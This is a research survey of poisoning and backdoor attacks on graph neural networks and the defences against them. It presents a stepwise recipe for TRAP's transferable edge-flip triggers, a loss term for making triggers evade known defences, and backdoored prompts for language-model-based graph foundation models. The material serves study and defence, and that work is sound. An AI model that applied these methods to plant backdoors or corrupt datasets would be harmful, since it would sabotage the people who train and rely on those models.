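| Model and dataset | Clean training | Random changes | MUGEN |
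|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, MUTAG | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| GIN, MUTAG | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| GCN, ENZYMES | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| GIN, ENZYMES | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.19 |
| GCN, PROTEINS | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| GIN, PROTEINS | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.37 |

On PROTEINS, a model that always predicts the larger class would score about 0.37, so GIN appears to have learned nothing useful. On ENZYMES, random guessing would score about 0.17, and both models came close. The result for GCN on MUTAG is weaker, because random changes alone caused half of the damage and the model still scored 0.66.

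Changing the allowed shift gave less regular results. For GCN on PROTEINS, accuracy fell by 26.8 points with a limit of 0.1 standard deviations, 16.1 with 0.2 and 14.3 with 0.3. The larger limits permit every change that the smaller one does, so the smaller drops in accuracy must come from imperfect optimisation or variation between training runs.

MUGEN protected the other tasks unevenly. Models trained on its version of ENZYMES lost only 0.014 to 0.023 in F1 when classifying nodes, and GraphSAGE still reached 0.94. An unauthorised trainer who wanted to classify nodes could use that release almost as if it were clean. On the PubMed citation network, node classification lost 0.20 to 0.25 in F1, but link prediction lost at most 0.022 in AUC, the probability that the model ranks a real edge above a false one. GCN's AUC on clean PubMed data was 0.97. Link prediction lost more on Cora, where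 AUC fell by 0.06 to 0.14.

The experiments did not use any dataset for all three tasks. They used the collections of separate graphs for graph classification and, where node labels existed, node classification, but not for link prediction, which worked poorly on them even with clean data. Cora and PubMed are single graphs, so the experiments used them only for node classification and link prediction.

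MUGEN is much faster than GraphCloak's optimised methods. With a GCN surrogate, it took 26 seconds for MUTAG on an ordinary processor and about nine minutes for ENZYMES on a consumer graphics card. GraphCloak's feature method took about three hours for MUTAG and four for ENZYMES, though probably on different hardware. The MUGEN experiments did not include class subgraphs, which GraphCloak added to all of ENZYMES in about two minutes, so it is unclear whether MUGEN beats this faster method.

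## Whether poisoned graphs harm models the attacker did not train on

A data owner who publishes altered graphs can't choose which model someone will train on them. Neither can an attacker who slips poisoned graphs into a shared collection. If they choose their alterations with a surrogate model, they have to hope that the same alterations harm the victim. Researchers call this transfer, but they use the word for four different things:

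- Transfer to new graphs: the attack works on graphs that the attacker didn't use to design it. RL-S2V's policy did this when it edited 150 new graphs without querying the classifier.
- Transfer to another architecture: alterations chosen with a GCN, for example, also harm a GIN.
- Transfer to another training procedure: the victim trains for longer than the surrogate did, from different starting weights, or towards a different objective.
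- Transfer to another dataset or task: the attacker prepares the attack with one collection of graphs or one set of labels, and the victim uses another.

For architectures, the natural measure is the accuracy that victim $B$ loses when the attacker used surrogate $A$:

$$\Delta_{A \to B} = \mathrm{Acc}(B \text{ trained on clean graphs}) - \mathrm{Acc}(B \text{ trained on graphs altered with } A)$$

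A small $\Delta_{A \to B}$ is evidence of poor transfer only if $\Delta_{B \to B}$ is large. If $\Delta_{B \to B}$ is also small, the attack is weak even when the surrogate matches the victim.

### Unlearnable graphs and other architectures

GraphCloak's main transfer test used a GCN surrogate and trained GAT and GIN on the altered graphs, but much of it repeats the main results. Liu, Fan and colleagues give the same poisoned accuracies for GAT in both sets of results. They explain that their software couldn't compute edge gradients for GAT, so they had always used a GCN to choose its edge flips. The GIN results on ENZYMES are also repeats. The table therefore compares the two surrogates only for GIN on two film datasets.

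| Training data | GIN accuracy on IMDB-MULTI (%) | GIN accuracy on IMDB-BINARY (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean graphs | 51.3 | 72.7 |
| Random edge flips | 48.8 | 68.0 |
| Edge flips chosen with GCN | 46.9 | 69.5 |
| Edge flips chosen with GIN | 50.3 | 66.2 |
| Feature changes chosen with GCN | 46.2 | 69.2 |
| Feature changes chosen with GIN | 45.9 | 65.8 |

Most of these figures have a standard deviation of 1 to 3 points. The edge flips chosen with GCN did about as much damage as random ones. The feature changes transferred fully on IMDB-MULTI and lost about half their effect on IMDB-BINARY.

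Liu, Fan and colleagues also tried other pairings of surrogate and victim, and most victims lost accuracy. They recommend GraphSAGE as the surrogate for edge flips and GIN for feature changes, but later in the paper they say that no surrogate was consistently the best.

Their class subgraphs need no surrogate model, so there can be no mismatch between surrogate and victim, but the damage still depended on the victim. On MUTAG, the method cut the accuracy of GCN and GIN to 36%, while GAT fell only from 80.7% to 76.3% and GraphSAGE from 79.8% to 73.7%.

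MUGEN provides better evidence because Liu, Zhao and Liu tested all 16 pairings of four architectures on three datasets. The table shows the macro-F1 lost on PROTEINS.

| Surrogate | GAT victim | GCN victim | GIN victim | GraphSAGE victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAT | 0.153 | 0.092 | 0.089 | 0.079 |
| GCN | 0.317 | 0.165 | 0.212 | 0.252 |
| GIN | 0.322 | 0.192 | 0.263 | 0.355 |
| GraphSAGE | 0.161 | 0.035 | 0.205 | 0.279 |

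The average loss in F1 was 0.22 when the surrogate matched the victim and 0.19 when it didn't. The corresponding averages were 0.29 and 0.27 on MUTAG, and 0.37 for both on ENZYMES. The surrogate's strength mattered more than its similarity to the victim. The GAT victim lost twice as much F1 from alterations made with GIN as from those made with GAT. Individual results are noisy, though, and the loss of 0.089 for a GIN victim with a GAT surrogate has a standard deviation of 0.127 over three runs.

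MUGEN probably transfers well because its clustering loss shifts the node features of each class in a consistent direction, and every architecture uses those features directly. Liu, Zhao and Liu applied GraphCloak's edge flips to ENZYMES and found that they transferred less consistently than feature changes. By the measure above, however, the flips were weak even when the surrogate matched. They lowered accuracy by about 8 points on average with or without a matching surrogate, while the feature changes lowered it by 34 points with one and 32 without. Flips chosen with GCN did not lower GCN's accuracy.

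### TRAP, a backdoor built to transfer

*Transferable Graph Backdoor Attack* (Yang, De Vel and colleagues, 2022) introduces TRAP, a backdoor for an attacker who knows nothing about the victim model. Its trigger is a different set of edge flips for each graph.

1. Train a small GCN surrogate on clean graphs.
2. Pick random graphs from outside the target class and change their labels to the target.
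3. For each of these graphs, compute the derivative $g_{uv}$ of the loss on the target label for every node pair, and score the pair as $g_{uv}(2a_{uv} - 1)$, where $a_{uv}$ is 1 if the edge exists and 0 if it doesn't.
4. Flip the five pairs with the highest scores.
5. Add the altered graphs to the training data. To use the backdoor later, repeat steps 3 and 4 on the test graph.

An existing edge with a derivative of 0.4 scores 0.4, so deleting it should move the surrogate towards the target label. A missing edge with the same derivative scores −0.4, so TRAP does not add it.

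Five flips equal 0.3% of the edge count of an average graph in WinMal, a dataset of function calls in harmful and harmless Windows programs. Graphs in the Fingerprint dataset have only 7.6 edges on average, so five flips equal two thirds of their edge count.

Yang and colleagues tested transfer to other architectures, keeping the dataset and training settings the same. They always used a GCN surrogate, poisoned 5% of the training graphs and trained each victim from scratch. They compared TRAP with the 2020 random-subgraph attack and with GTA, both of which used five-node triggers. The table gives the attack success rates (%).

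| Dataset | Attack | GCN victim | GAT victim | GIN victim | GraphSAGE victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRANKENSTEIN | Random subgraph | 83.6 | 50.8 | 92.1 | 86.8 |
| | GTA | 94.3 | 90.2 | 68.0 | 95.2 |
| | TRAP | 96.0 | 82.1 | 98.2 | 100 |
| Fingerprint | Random subgraph | 29.6 | 36.0 | 38.6 | 42.1 |
| | GTA | 68.2 | 69.4 | 43.2 | 65.9 |
| | TRAP | 72.4 | 86.2 | 75.9 | 58.6 |
| PROTEINS | Random subgraph | 33.3 | 25.8 | 47.0 | 33.3 |
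| | GTA | 41.4 | 52.9 | 65.5 | 55.2 |
| | TRAP | 77.8 | 55.6 | 68.9 | 55.6 |
| WinMal | Random subgraph | 49.1 | 40.0 | 60.0 | 58.2 |
| | GTA | 11.8 | 46.2 | 30.6 | 16.1 |
| | TRAP | 75.9 | 72.2 | 61.1 | 61.1 |

TRAP succeeded 81% of the time on average against GCN victims and 73% against the other three architectures, so its success rate fell only a little in transfer. It lowered clean accuracy by at most 2.4 points.

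GTA did worse, but poor transfer was not the reason, since it averaged 54% against GCN, the architecture of its surrogate, and 58% against the others. It scored only 11.8% on WinMal even though the target's architecture matched the surrogate's. Xi and colleagues had reported 100% on WinMal, but their attacker tampers with the model's weights, which is far more direct than poisoning the data.

In a second test, the victims' layers were twice as wide as the surrogate's. TRAP's average over all 16 combinations fell from 75% to 73%, and GTA's from 57% to 45%. Yang and colleagues conclude that GTA is sensitive to the victim's structure. But the random subgraph's average also fell, from 50% to 40%, even though it uses no surrogate, so wider networks may simply be harder to backdoor at this poisoning rate.

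The success rates on PROTEINS are consistent with a test of only 45 triggered graphs for TRAP and about 30 for GTA, so each has a sampling error of 7 to 9 points. TRAP's rates may also reflect more than poisoning, because its triggers are evasion attacks on the surrogate, and evasion attacks often fool other models that have never seen poisoned data. Yang and colleagues suggest this as one reason for the transfer, but they did not test the triggers on victims trained on clean data, so the success rate without poisoning is unknown. Poisoning clearly contributed, because raising the poisoning rate from 1% to 7% raised the success rate on FRANKENSTEIN from about 60% to 96% for GCN.

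### When the victim trains differently

Dineen and colleagues rewarded their agent after training a model for one more epoch, when that model had already learned from the clean graphs. A victim would train a model from scratch on the poisoned set, and the edits that do the most damage in one epoch may not do the most damage by the end of training.

Suppose an edit changes the gradient of the training loss by $d$, and $H$ is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. Starting from weights that fit the clean data, one training step of size $\alpha$ moves the weights by

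$$\Delta\theta_{\text{one step}} = -\alpha\, d$$

and training to the end moves them by

$$\Delta\theta_{\text{final}} = -H^{-1} d$$

The second formula is exact if the loss is quadratic and approximate otherwise. For example, suppose a model has two weights, and the clean graphs constrain the first strongly (second derivative 1) and the second weakly (0.01). One edit changes the first weight's gradient by 0.1, and another changes the second weight's gradient by 0.05. After one gradient step of size 0.1, the edits have moved their weights by 0.01 and 0.005, so the first edit looks twice as strong. After full training, the first weight has shifted by 0.1 and the second by 5, which is fifty times as far.

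In the simplified backdoor classifier, the weight on the trigger is only loosely constrained, because no clean graph pushes it down. A one-epoch reward would therefore tend to undervalue the shortcuts that make backdoors and unlearnable graphs so effective.

The closest measurement comes from node classification, where Zügner and Günnemann cut the surrogate's training from 100 steps to 10, which strengthened their attack on one citation network and weakened it on another. For graph classifiers, Xi and colleagues write that GTA gets weaker without its periodic full retraining, but they give no success rates for the comparison. Neither Dineen and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues compared one epoch with training from scratch. MUGEN's surrogate trains while its data is still changing, and the finished data harms victims trained from scratch, so partial training during the search doesn't necessarily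 make an attack fail.

A victim can also use a different training objective from the attacker's. Liu, Zhao and Liu tested two methods that learn node vectors without labels, using features that MUGEN had altered to mislead supervised training. GraphMAE hides some node features and trains the network to reconstruct them. GRACE makes two randomly altered copies of a graph and trains the network to give each node similar vectors in both. The table shows the macro-F1 lost in graph classification on PROTEINS.

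| Victim's network | Supervised training | GraphMAE | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAT | 0.153 | 0.202 | – |
| GCN | 0.165 | 0.170 | 0.097 |
| GIN | 0.263 | 0.118 | – |
| GraphSAGE | 0.279 | 0.272 | – |

The damage persisted in every case, though GIN's F1 fell less than half as much with GraphMAE as with supervised training. The altered features did 0.12 to 0.27 more damage than random noise of the same size, so the size of the changes alone does not explain the losses.

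### Unknown classifiers and other tasks

In GTA, the attacker supplies the GNN and so knows its architecture, but doesn't know which classifier the user will add on top. Xi and colleagues took a GCN pretrained on 456,000 molecules and planted a backdoor in it using 1% of the data from a toxicity task. The attack succeeded 96.4% of the time with an ordinary neural classifier on top, 99.5% with naive Bayes, 90.1% with a random forest and 94.0% with gradient boosting.

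This makes sense, because GTA's loss makes the readouts of triggered graphs more similar to those of the target class, and any reasonable classifier gives similar readouts similar labels. But naive Bayes, random forests and gradient boosting provide no gradient for fine-tuning the GNN, so the backdoored weights presumably stayed fixed in those tests, which would make the attack easier.

The pretraining data and the user's data were different in these experiments, but the attacker had a small sample of the user's data. On the AIDS molecules, GTA succeeded 94.4% of the time with a sample of 0.2% of the dataset, which is four molecules. This shows that the backdoor survives a change of dataset when the attacker knows where the model will be used, but not that it works on a task the attacker has never seen.

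A data owner who uses GraphCloak wants to hide one label and leave others learnable. Liu, Fan and colleagues tested this on a dataset of molecules and their smells, as well as on the toxicity data. On the smell dataset, accuracy on the hidden label fell by 11 to 36 points across methods and architectures. The poison also lowered accuracy on an unrelated label, which was meant to stay learnable, by 7 to 12 points. For the feature changes, the drops were 11.2 to 16.7 points for the hidden label and 9.6 to 11.6 for the other, so the two ranges overlapped.

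### Contrastive learning, prompts and language models

The most direct work on varying the victim's learning method concerns node classification. *Cross-Paradigm Graph Backdoor Attacks with Promptable Subgraph Triggers* (Liu and Li, 2025) considers victims that use supervised learning, contrastive learning (such as GRACE) or prompt learning. In prompt learning, a developer freezes a pretrained network and trains only a small classifier and a prompt, which is a small addition to the network's input.

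Liu and Li trained GTA's triggers with a supervised GCN on the PubMed citation network. The triggers succeeded 88.8% of the time against a GCN and 88.1% against a GAT, which has a different architecture. They succeeded only 31.5% of the time against GRACE and 21.3% against a prompt-based model, which both use different learning methods.

The paper's own attack, CP-GBA, starts from real subgraphs around nodes of the target class. It clusters them, keeps a few representative ones as triggers, and gives each poisoned node the trigger whose node vectors are most similar to its own. It then trains a prompt and classifier on a frozen network, adjusts the triggers to push nodes into the target class, and repeats these two steps. Its success rate, averaged over all three kinds of victim, was between 92% and 96% on four datasets, compared with 63% to 73% for the best earlier attack on each dataset.

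These averages include some victim models that hardly work. The prompt-based model that resisted GTA had a clean accuracy of only 43% on PubMed, which has three classes. Liu and Li's theoretical explanation is that some added subgraph can always produce the output vector the attacker wants. Even if this is true, training may not find such a subgraph, and the same one may not work on many models. An experiment meant to show that prompt learning produces the best triggers is also hard to interpret, because its clean accuracies on Cora range from 32% to 83%. This suggests that the victim models changed along with the method for training the triggers.

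Xue, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Stealthy Dual-Trigger Backdoors*, attack graph foundation models, which are large pretrained models meant for many tasks. Their target models use a language model to process the text attached to each node, and label a node by matching its vector to written descriptions of the classes. The attacker knows the pretrained model's weights and the training data for the prompt. The attacker leaves the model unchanged and publishes a backdoored prompt for others to download.

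Users in this setting submit raw text, so the attacker can't edit the features computed from it. Older attacks lost most of their effect when they could change only the graph's structure. Xue and colleagues therefore combine a rewritten text with a small attached subgraph. They report that the attack also works on other foundation models and on unseen data. Because a prompt fits the feature space of one model, the result on other models may mean only that the method works again when the attacker repeats it for another model. The models they attack also classify nodes rather than whole graphs.

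Language models can also make the victim harder to poison. In *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?*, Ma, Wang and Yan (2026) combined eight ways of turning text into node features with three GNNs, giving 24 victims unknown to the attacker. Under six attacks on edges and three on text, these victims lost a smaller share of their accuracy than a baseline with simple text features. One of the four datasets was released after many of the language models, and the advantage did not depend on the models having already seen the test data. An attack on both edges and text did more damage than an attack on either alone.

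Ma, Wang and Yan tested only node classification, but argue that the results generalise to other graph tasks because they all rely on message passing. GradArgmax is a reason to doubt this, since it was much more effective against node classifiers than against the graph classifiers in the component-counting task.

### Poison found by reinforcement learning

No one has measured any of the four kinds of transfer for the poisoned training sets that the 2021 agent found. Dineen and colleagues rewarded and evaluated the agent on the same 30 test graphs, with one architecture, one training procedure and one type of artificial data. NIPA's agent, by contrast, chose its edits using a surrogate, and the researchers then measured the damage on a trained GNN, but the task was node classification.

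The 2021 agent's poisoned graphs may also harm other models, because it inserted dense random subgraphs, a crude change that most architectures would respond to. But its victim model used only node degrees and averaged them over the graph, so the agent may have learned which graphs matter to that particular network. A GIN that sums its node vectors also responds to the size of a graph, so different training graphs could matter to it.

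The test would involve training four architectures from scratch on the clean set, the agent's set and a randomly poisoned set, with ten random seeds for each combination, and measuring accuracy on graphs that the agent never used. At 70 epochs each, these 120 training runs would take 8,400 epochs, about half of the 17,500 that the ten repetitions of the agent's search took.

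## Detecting and removing poisoned graphs

Someone training a classifier on untrusted graphs can inspect the graphs before training, use a training method that resists poison, or repair the trained model. Any of these can lower the attack success rate just by making the model less accurate, so the rate means little without the accuracy on clean graphs. Even a perfect defence against a backdoor wouldn't reduce the success rate to zero, because a trigger also causes errors in models trained only on clean graphs, as the random subgraph triggers from 2020 did on COLLAB.

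### Searching for dense subgraphs

The default trigger in 2020 was a dense cluster, so a trainer might search each graph for its densest part and delete the edges there. Zhang and colleagues tried this and gave the search the size of the trigger. The search still rarely found the trigger, and deleting the edges reduced accuracy a lot.

| | Bitcoin | Twitter | COLLAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggers found (%) | 13 | 5 | 2 |
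| Clean accuracy without and with the defence (%) | 70, 53 | 69, 58 | 75, 59 |
| Attack success without and with the defence (%) | 78, 71 | 82, 77 | 75, 74 |

The search fails because these datasets are full of dense groups of nodes. The average Twitter and COLLAB graphs have edges between about half of their node pairs. The Bitcoin trigger has only three nodes, and a random 12-node graph with Bitcoin's average density contains about nine triangles. If the trigger is a triangle, picking one of them at random would find it about 11% of the time, close to the measured 13%. On Bitcoin, deleting the densest part of every graph left a two-class model only slightly better than guessing.

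Molecules have no such dense groups, so the same search would probably work much better on them, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test it on any. They point out that an attacker could use a sparser trigger, and their attack still worked when the trigger was sparser than the average clean graph.

### Scoring graphs for anomalies

An anomaly detector learns what ordinary graphs look like and gives unusual ones a high score. Liu, Fan and colleagues ran seven detectors on IMDB-BINARY before and after applying GraphCloak. They conclude that most detectors were ineffective, and that most rated the graphs with altered features as less anomalous than the originals.

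The second conclusion seems to come from a sign error. Two of the detectors, including CoLA, give negative scores. CoLA's score rose from −6.24 on the clean graphs to −3.85 on the graphs with altered features, but dividing the increase by a negative number turned it into a 38% decrease. With the signs corrected, four of the seven detectors rated the graphs with altered features as more anomalous than the clean ones, and three did so for the graphs with class subgraphs.

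The averages also don't show how well the scores separate altered graphs from clean ones. Two detectors gave scores 31% to 36% lower after the feature changes and the class subgraphs, and a consistent drop can reveal an altered graph as well as a rise can. But a trainer needs clean graphs for comparison and may have none if the owner altered every graph. Class subgraphs should be detectable without clean graphs, because every graph in a class contains the same five-node pattern. Counting small subgraphs in each class might reveal the pattern, but Liu, Fan and colleagues did not test this.

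Wang and colleagues measured separation directly in their tests of DPSBA, using AUC, the chance that a triggered graph scores as more anomalous than a clean one. On the AIDS molecules, with a standard GNN as the surrogate, DPSBA had an AUC of 73%. Four of the five older triggers had AUCs between 97% and 99.7%, and the fifth, the most common motif, had 89%. The older triggers were much harder to detect on other datasets. For example, the random subgraph had an AUC of 98% on AIDS, but 80% on FRANKENSTEIN, 70% on PROTEINS and 68% on ENZYMES.

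On AIDS, when the attacker kept the original labels instead of changing them, the detector's AUC fell from 98% to 61% for the random subgraph but stayed at 98% for GTA. If the detector scores graphs without using their labels, the fall must come from the attacker's choice of graphs, since an attacker who keeps the labels poisons only graphs that already belong to the target class.

A trainer could use the scores to discard the most suspicious graphs. Suppose 50 of 1,000 training molecules carry a trigger, and the trainer discards the 50 with the highest scores. If the scores of clean and poisoned graphs follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 99% means that more than 40 of the discarded graphs are poisoned. At an AUC of 73%, only about 10 are poisoned and the other 40 or so are clean.

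Wang and colleagues ran this filter on AIDS, removing the 5% of training graphs with the highest scores. The older attacks became much less successful, while DPSBA's success rate fell only slightly. Wang and colleagues explain that a few remaining poisoned graphs are enough to plant the backdoor, and that DPSBA survived even when the filter caught most of its poisoned graphs. But an AUC of 73% suggests that the filter missed most of them, which would explain the result more simply. The trainer in this test also removed exactly as many graphs as the attacker had poisoned, a number a real trainer wouldn't know.

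Another approach is to compare suspicious graphs with each other. *Boosting Graph Robustness Against Backdoor Attacks* (2025) reports that existing attacks often generate excessively similar triggers, and its defence, SimGuard, uses this similarity to identify them.

### Finding the subgraph behind a prediction

A trigger has to dominate the model's prediction to work. Jiang and Li (2022), in *Defending Against Backdoor Attack on Graph Nerual Network by Explainability*, use this to find triggers in the graphs that a deployed model receives. An explanation method scores how much each edge contributed to the prediction. Let $S$ be the subgraph made of the most important edges and $G \setminus S$ the graph without them. For a predicted label $y$, they compute

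$$\text{fidelity} = f(G)_y - f(G \setminus S)_y, \qquad \text{infidelity} = f(G)_y - f(S)_y$$

and subtract the second from the first. The term $f(G)_y$ cancels, so the final score is $f(S)_y - f(G \setminus S)_y$, the model's confidence when it sees only the important edges minus its confidence when it sees only the others.

Suppose a model assigns the attacker's label to a triggered molecule with probability 0.90 given only the trigger and 0.15 given only the rest. The score is the difference, 0.75. In a clean molecule, the evidence is usually spread over many bonds, so the two probabilities might be 0.65 and 0.60, for a score of 0.05.

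The defence works as follows.

1. Compute the score for every graph in a small clean validation set, and take the highest as the threshold.
2. Compute the score of each incoming graph, and treat the graph as triggered if it exceeds the threshold.
3. Delete the most important edges of a suspicious graph and classify what remains.

With 19 validation graphs, a new clean graph has a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding the threshold. In step 3, the trainer doesn't know how large the trigger is, so Jiang and Li estimate its size from the spread of the importance scores. If a few edges are far more important than the rest, the trigger is probably small, so the defence deletes few edges. If many edges matter about equally, it deletes more.

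On MUTAG, this reduced the success rate of a trigger with 20% as many nodes as the average graph from 77% to 5%. Jiang and Li report that accuracy fell by 4 points on AIDS with the same trigger size. The defence mostly misses triggers in sparse graphs, where every edge matters and the trigger may be almost the whole graph. Jiang and Li varied the trigger's size and density and the poisoning rate, but they did not test an attacker who designs a trigger to spread its influence over many edges.

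Two later methods use explanations to clean the training set before training the final model. *XGBD* (2023) trains a network on the suspicious data, extracts the explanatory subgraph of every training graph, and measures the model's loss on that subgraph alone. A trigger is easier to extract than the full set of features that determines a clean graph's class, so the losses of poisoned and clean graphs differ.

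*Identifying Backdoored Graphs in Graph Neural Network Training* (2024) combines seven measures derived from explanations. Its best F1 scores were 0.911 for random triggers, 0.884 for random triggers with the original labels and 0.859 for adaptively generated triggers. F1 combines the share of flagged graphs that are poisoned with the share of poisoned graphs that are flagged. If the two shares are equal, an F1 of 0.911 means finding about 46 of 50 poisoned graphs and wrongly flagging about four clean ones.

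Explanations that rank edges miss triggers that add no edges. The edge-deletion trigger described earlier only removes edges, and ABARC, the attack of Dong and colleagues, changes only node features.

*Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* (2026) proposes PRAETORIAN, a defence designed not to depend on any one kind of trigger. It looks for a property that an effective trigger must have, using the correlations within a group of nodes and the group's influence on nodes outside it. On a citation network, the two signals clearly separated trigger nodes from ordinary ones under two attacks, one of them GTA. Both attacks attach triggers to single nodes, and the signals may be weaker when the trigger has to influence a whole graph.

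### Training that resists poison

A trainer who can't tell which graphs are poisoned can change the training procedure instead. The simplest change is to stop early or use a smaller model. Jiang and Li found that a network with 4,611 weights learned the trigger more slowly than the real task, so stopping after 50 epochs almost disabled the backdoor without losing accuracy. A network with 27,973 weights learned both at almost the same speed. Early stopping would not help with unlearnable graphs, because their planted pattern is designed to be the easiest thing to learn.

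In adversarial training, the trainer edits each batch of graphs to raise the loss, then trains on the edited batch. The model should then rely less on patterns that a small edit can destroy. Liu, Fan and colleagues tested adversarial training on MUTAG against their own unlearnable graphs. The table gives accuracy (%) on clean test molecules after ordinary training and after adversarial training.

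| Training data | GCN | GIN | GraphSAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean graphs | 83.33, 86.84 | 87.72, 86.84 | 79.82, 34.21 |
| Optimised edge flips | 80.70, 68.42 | 74.56, 81.58 | 78.07, 71.05 |
| Optimised features | 83.33, 78.95 | 85.09, 78.95 | 83.33, 55.26 |
| Class subgraphs | 35.96, 34.21 | 35.96, 65.79 | 73.68, 57.89 |

They conclude that adversarial training can't undo their protection, and note that it often lowered accuracy. But it also lowered GraphSAGE's accuracy on clean data to 34.21%, the score of a model that gives all 38 test molecules the rarer label. A training procedure that fails on clean data can't test the protection. GIN's apparent recovery from class subgraphs, to 65.79%, is just as doubtful, because a model that always gives the more common label gets the same score. GIN's 7-point gain on the edge flips is the only result that looks like a real recovery, and it amounts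 to about three molecules.

Liu, Fan and colleagues also replaced the network's averaging over neighbours with a Soft Median, a weighted average that gives less weight to neighbours far from the median. With $c$ as a neighbour's distance from the median, $d$ as the number of features and $T$ as a setting, the weight is proportional to

$$\exp\left(-\frac{c}{T\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

If a node has four neighbours with the values 1, 1, 1 and 9, the ordinary average is 3. The median is 1, so with $T = 1$ and one feature, the outlier gets about 0.0003 times the weight of each other neighbour, and the weighted average is almost exactly 1.

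On PROTEINS, the Soft Median raised accuracy from 68.9% to 72.1% for graphs with altered features, but lowered it from 71.5% to 64.0% on clean graphs, from 66.7% to 57.5% on flipped edges and from 41.0% to 38.2% on class subgraphs. These comparisons use the accuracies because the gains and losses listed for PROTEINS don't match them and repeat three of the figures for IMDB-MULTI. A trainer would lose 7.5 points on clean data to gain about 3 on one kind of poison. The ordinary network's accuracies had standard deviations of 0.5 to 2 points.

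### Repairing a trained model

A developer who downloads a finished model can't inspect its training data, but can test whether the model has a backdoor. Neural Cleanse, a method from image classification, does this by reconstructing the trigger. For each class, it searches for the smallest change that makes the model assign that class to all graphs from the other classes. If one class needs a much smaller change than the rest, the model probably has a backdoor that targets that class.

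Dong and colleagues adapted Neural Cleanse to graphs by adding the same change to the features of every node. For the random-subgraph attack, the sizes of the changes were very different between the two classes. For ABARC, they were about as similar as for a clean model, so the test missed the backdoor. Neural Cleanse assumes that one change works for all graphs, but ABARC computes a separate change for each graph. The method is also weaker with only two classes, because it looks for an outlier among two numbers.

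Fine-tuning continues to train the suspicious model on clean graphs, without a detection step. In distillation, the developer fine-tunes a copy and then trains the original to imitate it. *Fine-tuning is Not Fine* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested both methods against GTA on PROTEINS. Before the repair, the attack succeeded 93.9% of the time on average, and clean accuracy was 74.4%. Each cell gives the attack success rate and the clean accuracy (%) after the repair.

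| Repair | Clean data | GCN | GAT | GIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 5% | 84, 72 | 86, 69 | 42, 60 |
| Fine-tuning | 20% | 63, 74 | 39, 72 | 23, 70 |
| Distillation | 5% | 72, 68 | 79, 68 | 41, 63 |
| Distillation | 20% | 59, 72 | 23, 74 | 21, 69 |

Their summary that fine-tuning needs 20% clean data to push the success rate below 25% is true only for GIN. The trigger still worked on the GCN 63% of the time. GIN's better result with 5% clean data is misleading too, since always predicting the larger class also scores 60%.

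Zhang, Sun and colleagues' own method, GraphNAD, fine-tunes a copy of the poisoned model on a small set of clean graphs, about 3% of the data, and then trains the original to match the copy's intermediate layers and the relationships between them. It reduced the attack success rate to below 5% across three attacks and four datasets, while accuracy fell by less than 5 points. When the clean graphs came from a different public dataset, the success rate was below 10%. GraphNAD did much better than ordinary distillation, which is puzzling because a copy fine-tuned on so few graphs should still contain most of the backdoor. They report that it also withstood adaptive attacks.

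Fine-pruning combines fine-tuning with removing neurons that are hardly active on clean graphs, on the assumption that these neurons respond to the trigger. Khan and colleagues tested it against BadImplant, using 5% to 10% of each dataset as clean data. On MNIST, the triggers still worked more than 90% of the time after pruning cut clean accuracy from 90% to below 40%. On the other four datasets, the attack's success rate stayed above 80% while clean accuracy fell by about a quarter to a half.

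Each of the three triggers has its own target label, so a model that gave every graph the same label would score an average of 33%. The broken models still distinguished the triggers after forgetting much of the real task, which suggests that the triggers use the same neurons as clean graphs, or more robust ones. Khan and colleagues did not test GraphNAD, which appeared a year earlier.

### Attacks designed with the defence in mind

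Most of these defences worked well against the triggers they were designed for and worse against later attacks. Label changes and rare subgraphs made the early triggers detectable, so DPSBA keeps the labels and trains its triggers to evade two detectors. Neural Cleanse assumes the attacker changes every graph in the same way, so ABARC changes each graph differently. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues gave this pattern as their reason for studying certified defences, which come with a proof. Six years later, *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* still calls the existing defences brittle under adaptive attacks, which are designed against a known defence.

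An attacker can often build such an attack by adding the defence to the objective:

$$\min_{\text{trigger}} \; L_{\text{atk}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{def}}$$

$L_{\text{def}}$ is high when the defence detects the trigger, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this term. DPSBA takes the same approach with its own discriminators.

A defence can still be useful if an adaptive attack beats it, because evading it can make the attack less effective. DPSBA, for example, has a lower success rate when it uses its discriminators. An attacker also can't revise a poisoned dataset after releasing it, so the trainer can apply defences that didn't exist when it was released.

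A fair test of a defence should therefore include an attacker who knows how it works and has tuned the trigger against it, and should report how much success the attacker gives up. It should compare the remaining success rate with that of a clean model on the same triggered graphs, and use a measure, such as macro-F1, that shows when a model gives every graph the same label. Filters should be tested without access to the poisoning rate. If the defence uses clean graphs, the obvious baseline is a new model trained on those graphs alone. If the 20% in the fine-tuning experiment refers to all of PROTEINS, the defender has more than 200 clean graphs, and a model trained on them would contain no backdoor.

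### What would catch the 2021 agent's poison

Nobody has tested a defence on the training graphs that Dineen and colleagues' agent altered, so the following is inferred from how the agent altered them. It inserted random subgraphs of ten nodes and about 34 edges into artificial graphs. Any ten nodes in a clean cycle or star have at most nine edges between them, and in a grid at most 13. The dense-subgraph search that failed on Twitter should therefore find the insertions in these graphs almost every time. Counting triangles would also work, since cycles, stars and grids have none and the inserted subgraph has about 50.

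Complete graphs are an exception, because any ten of their original nodes have 45 edges between them, so the inserted part is sparser. The new nodes would instead stand out by having far fewer neighbours than the rest, unless the attacker connected them to every other node.

The trainer could discard the suspicious graphs. This would remove little data, since the attack altered at most ten of the 150 graphs in an episode. Explanation-based detection would be a poorer choice because the model had no consistent trigger to rely on. Checking labels would not help because the attack did not change them.

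On real data, the same insertion would be obvious in a molecule, where it would give atoms about seven bonds each, but could easily go unnoticed in a COLLAB network. An attacker could also train an agent to avoid detection by subtracting a detector's anomaly score from the agent's reward, even if the detector provides no gradients, as with a triangle count.

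## Guarantees from partitioning, subsampling and voting

A certificate is a proof that a prediction cannot change under any attack within a stated budget. For poisoning, the statement concerns one test graph $G$ and has the form

$$f_{\hat D}(G) = f_D(G) \quad \text{for every } \hat D \text{ within } r \text{ changes of } D$$

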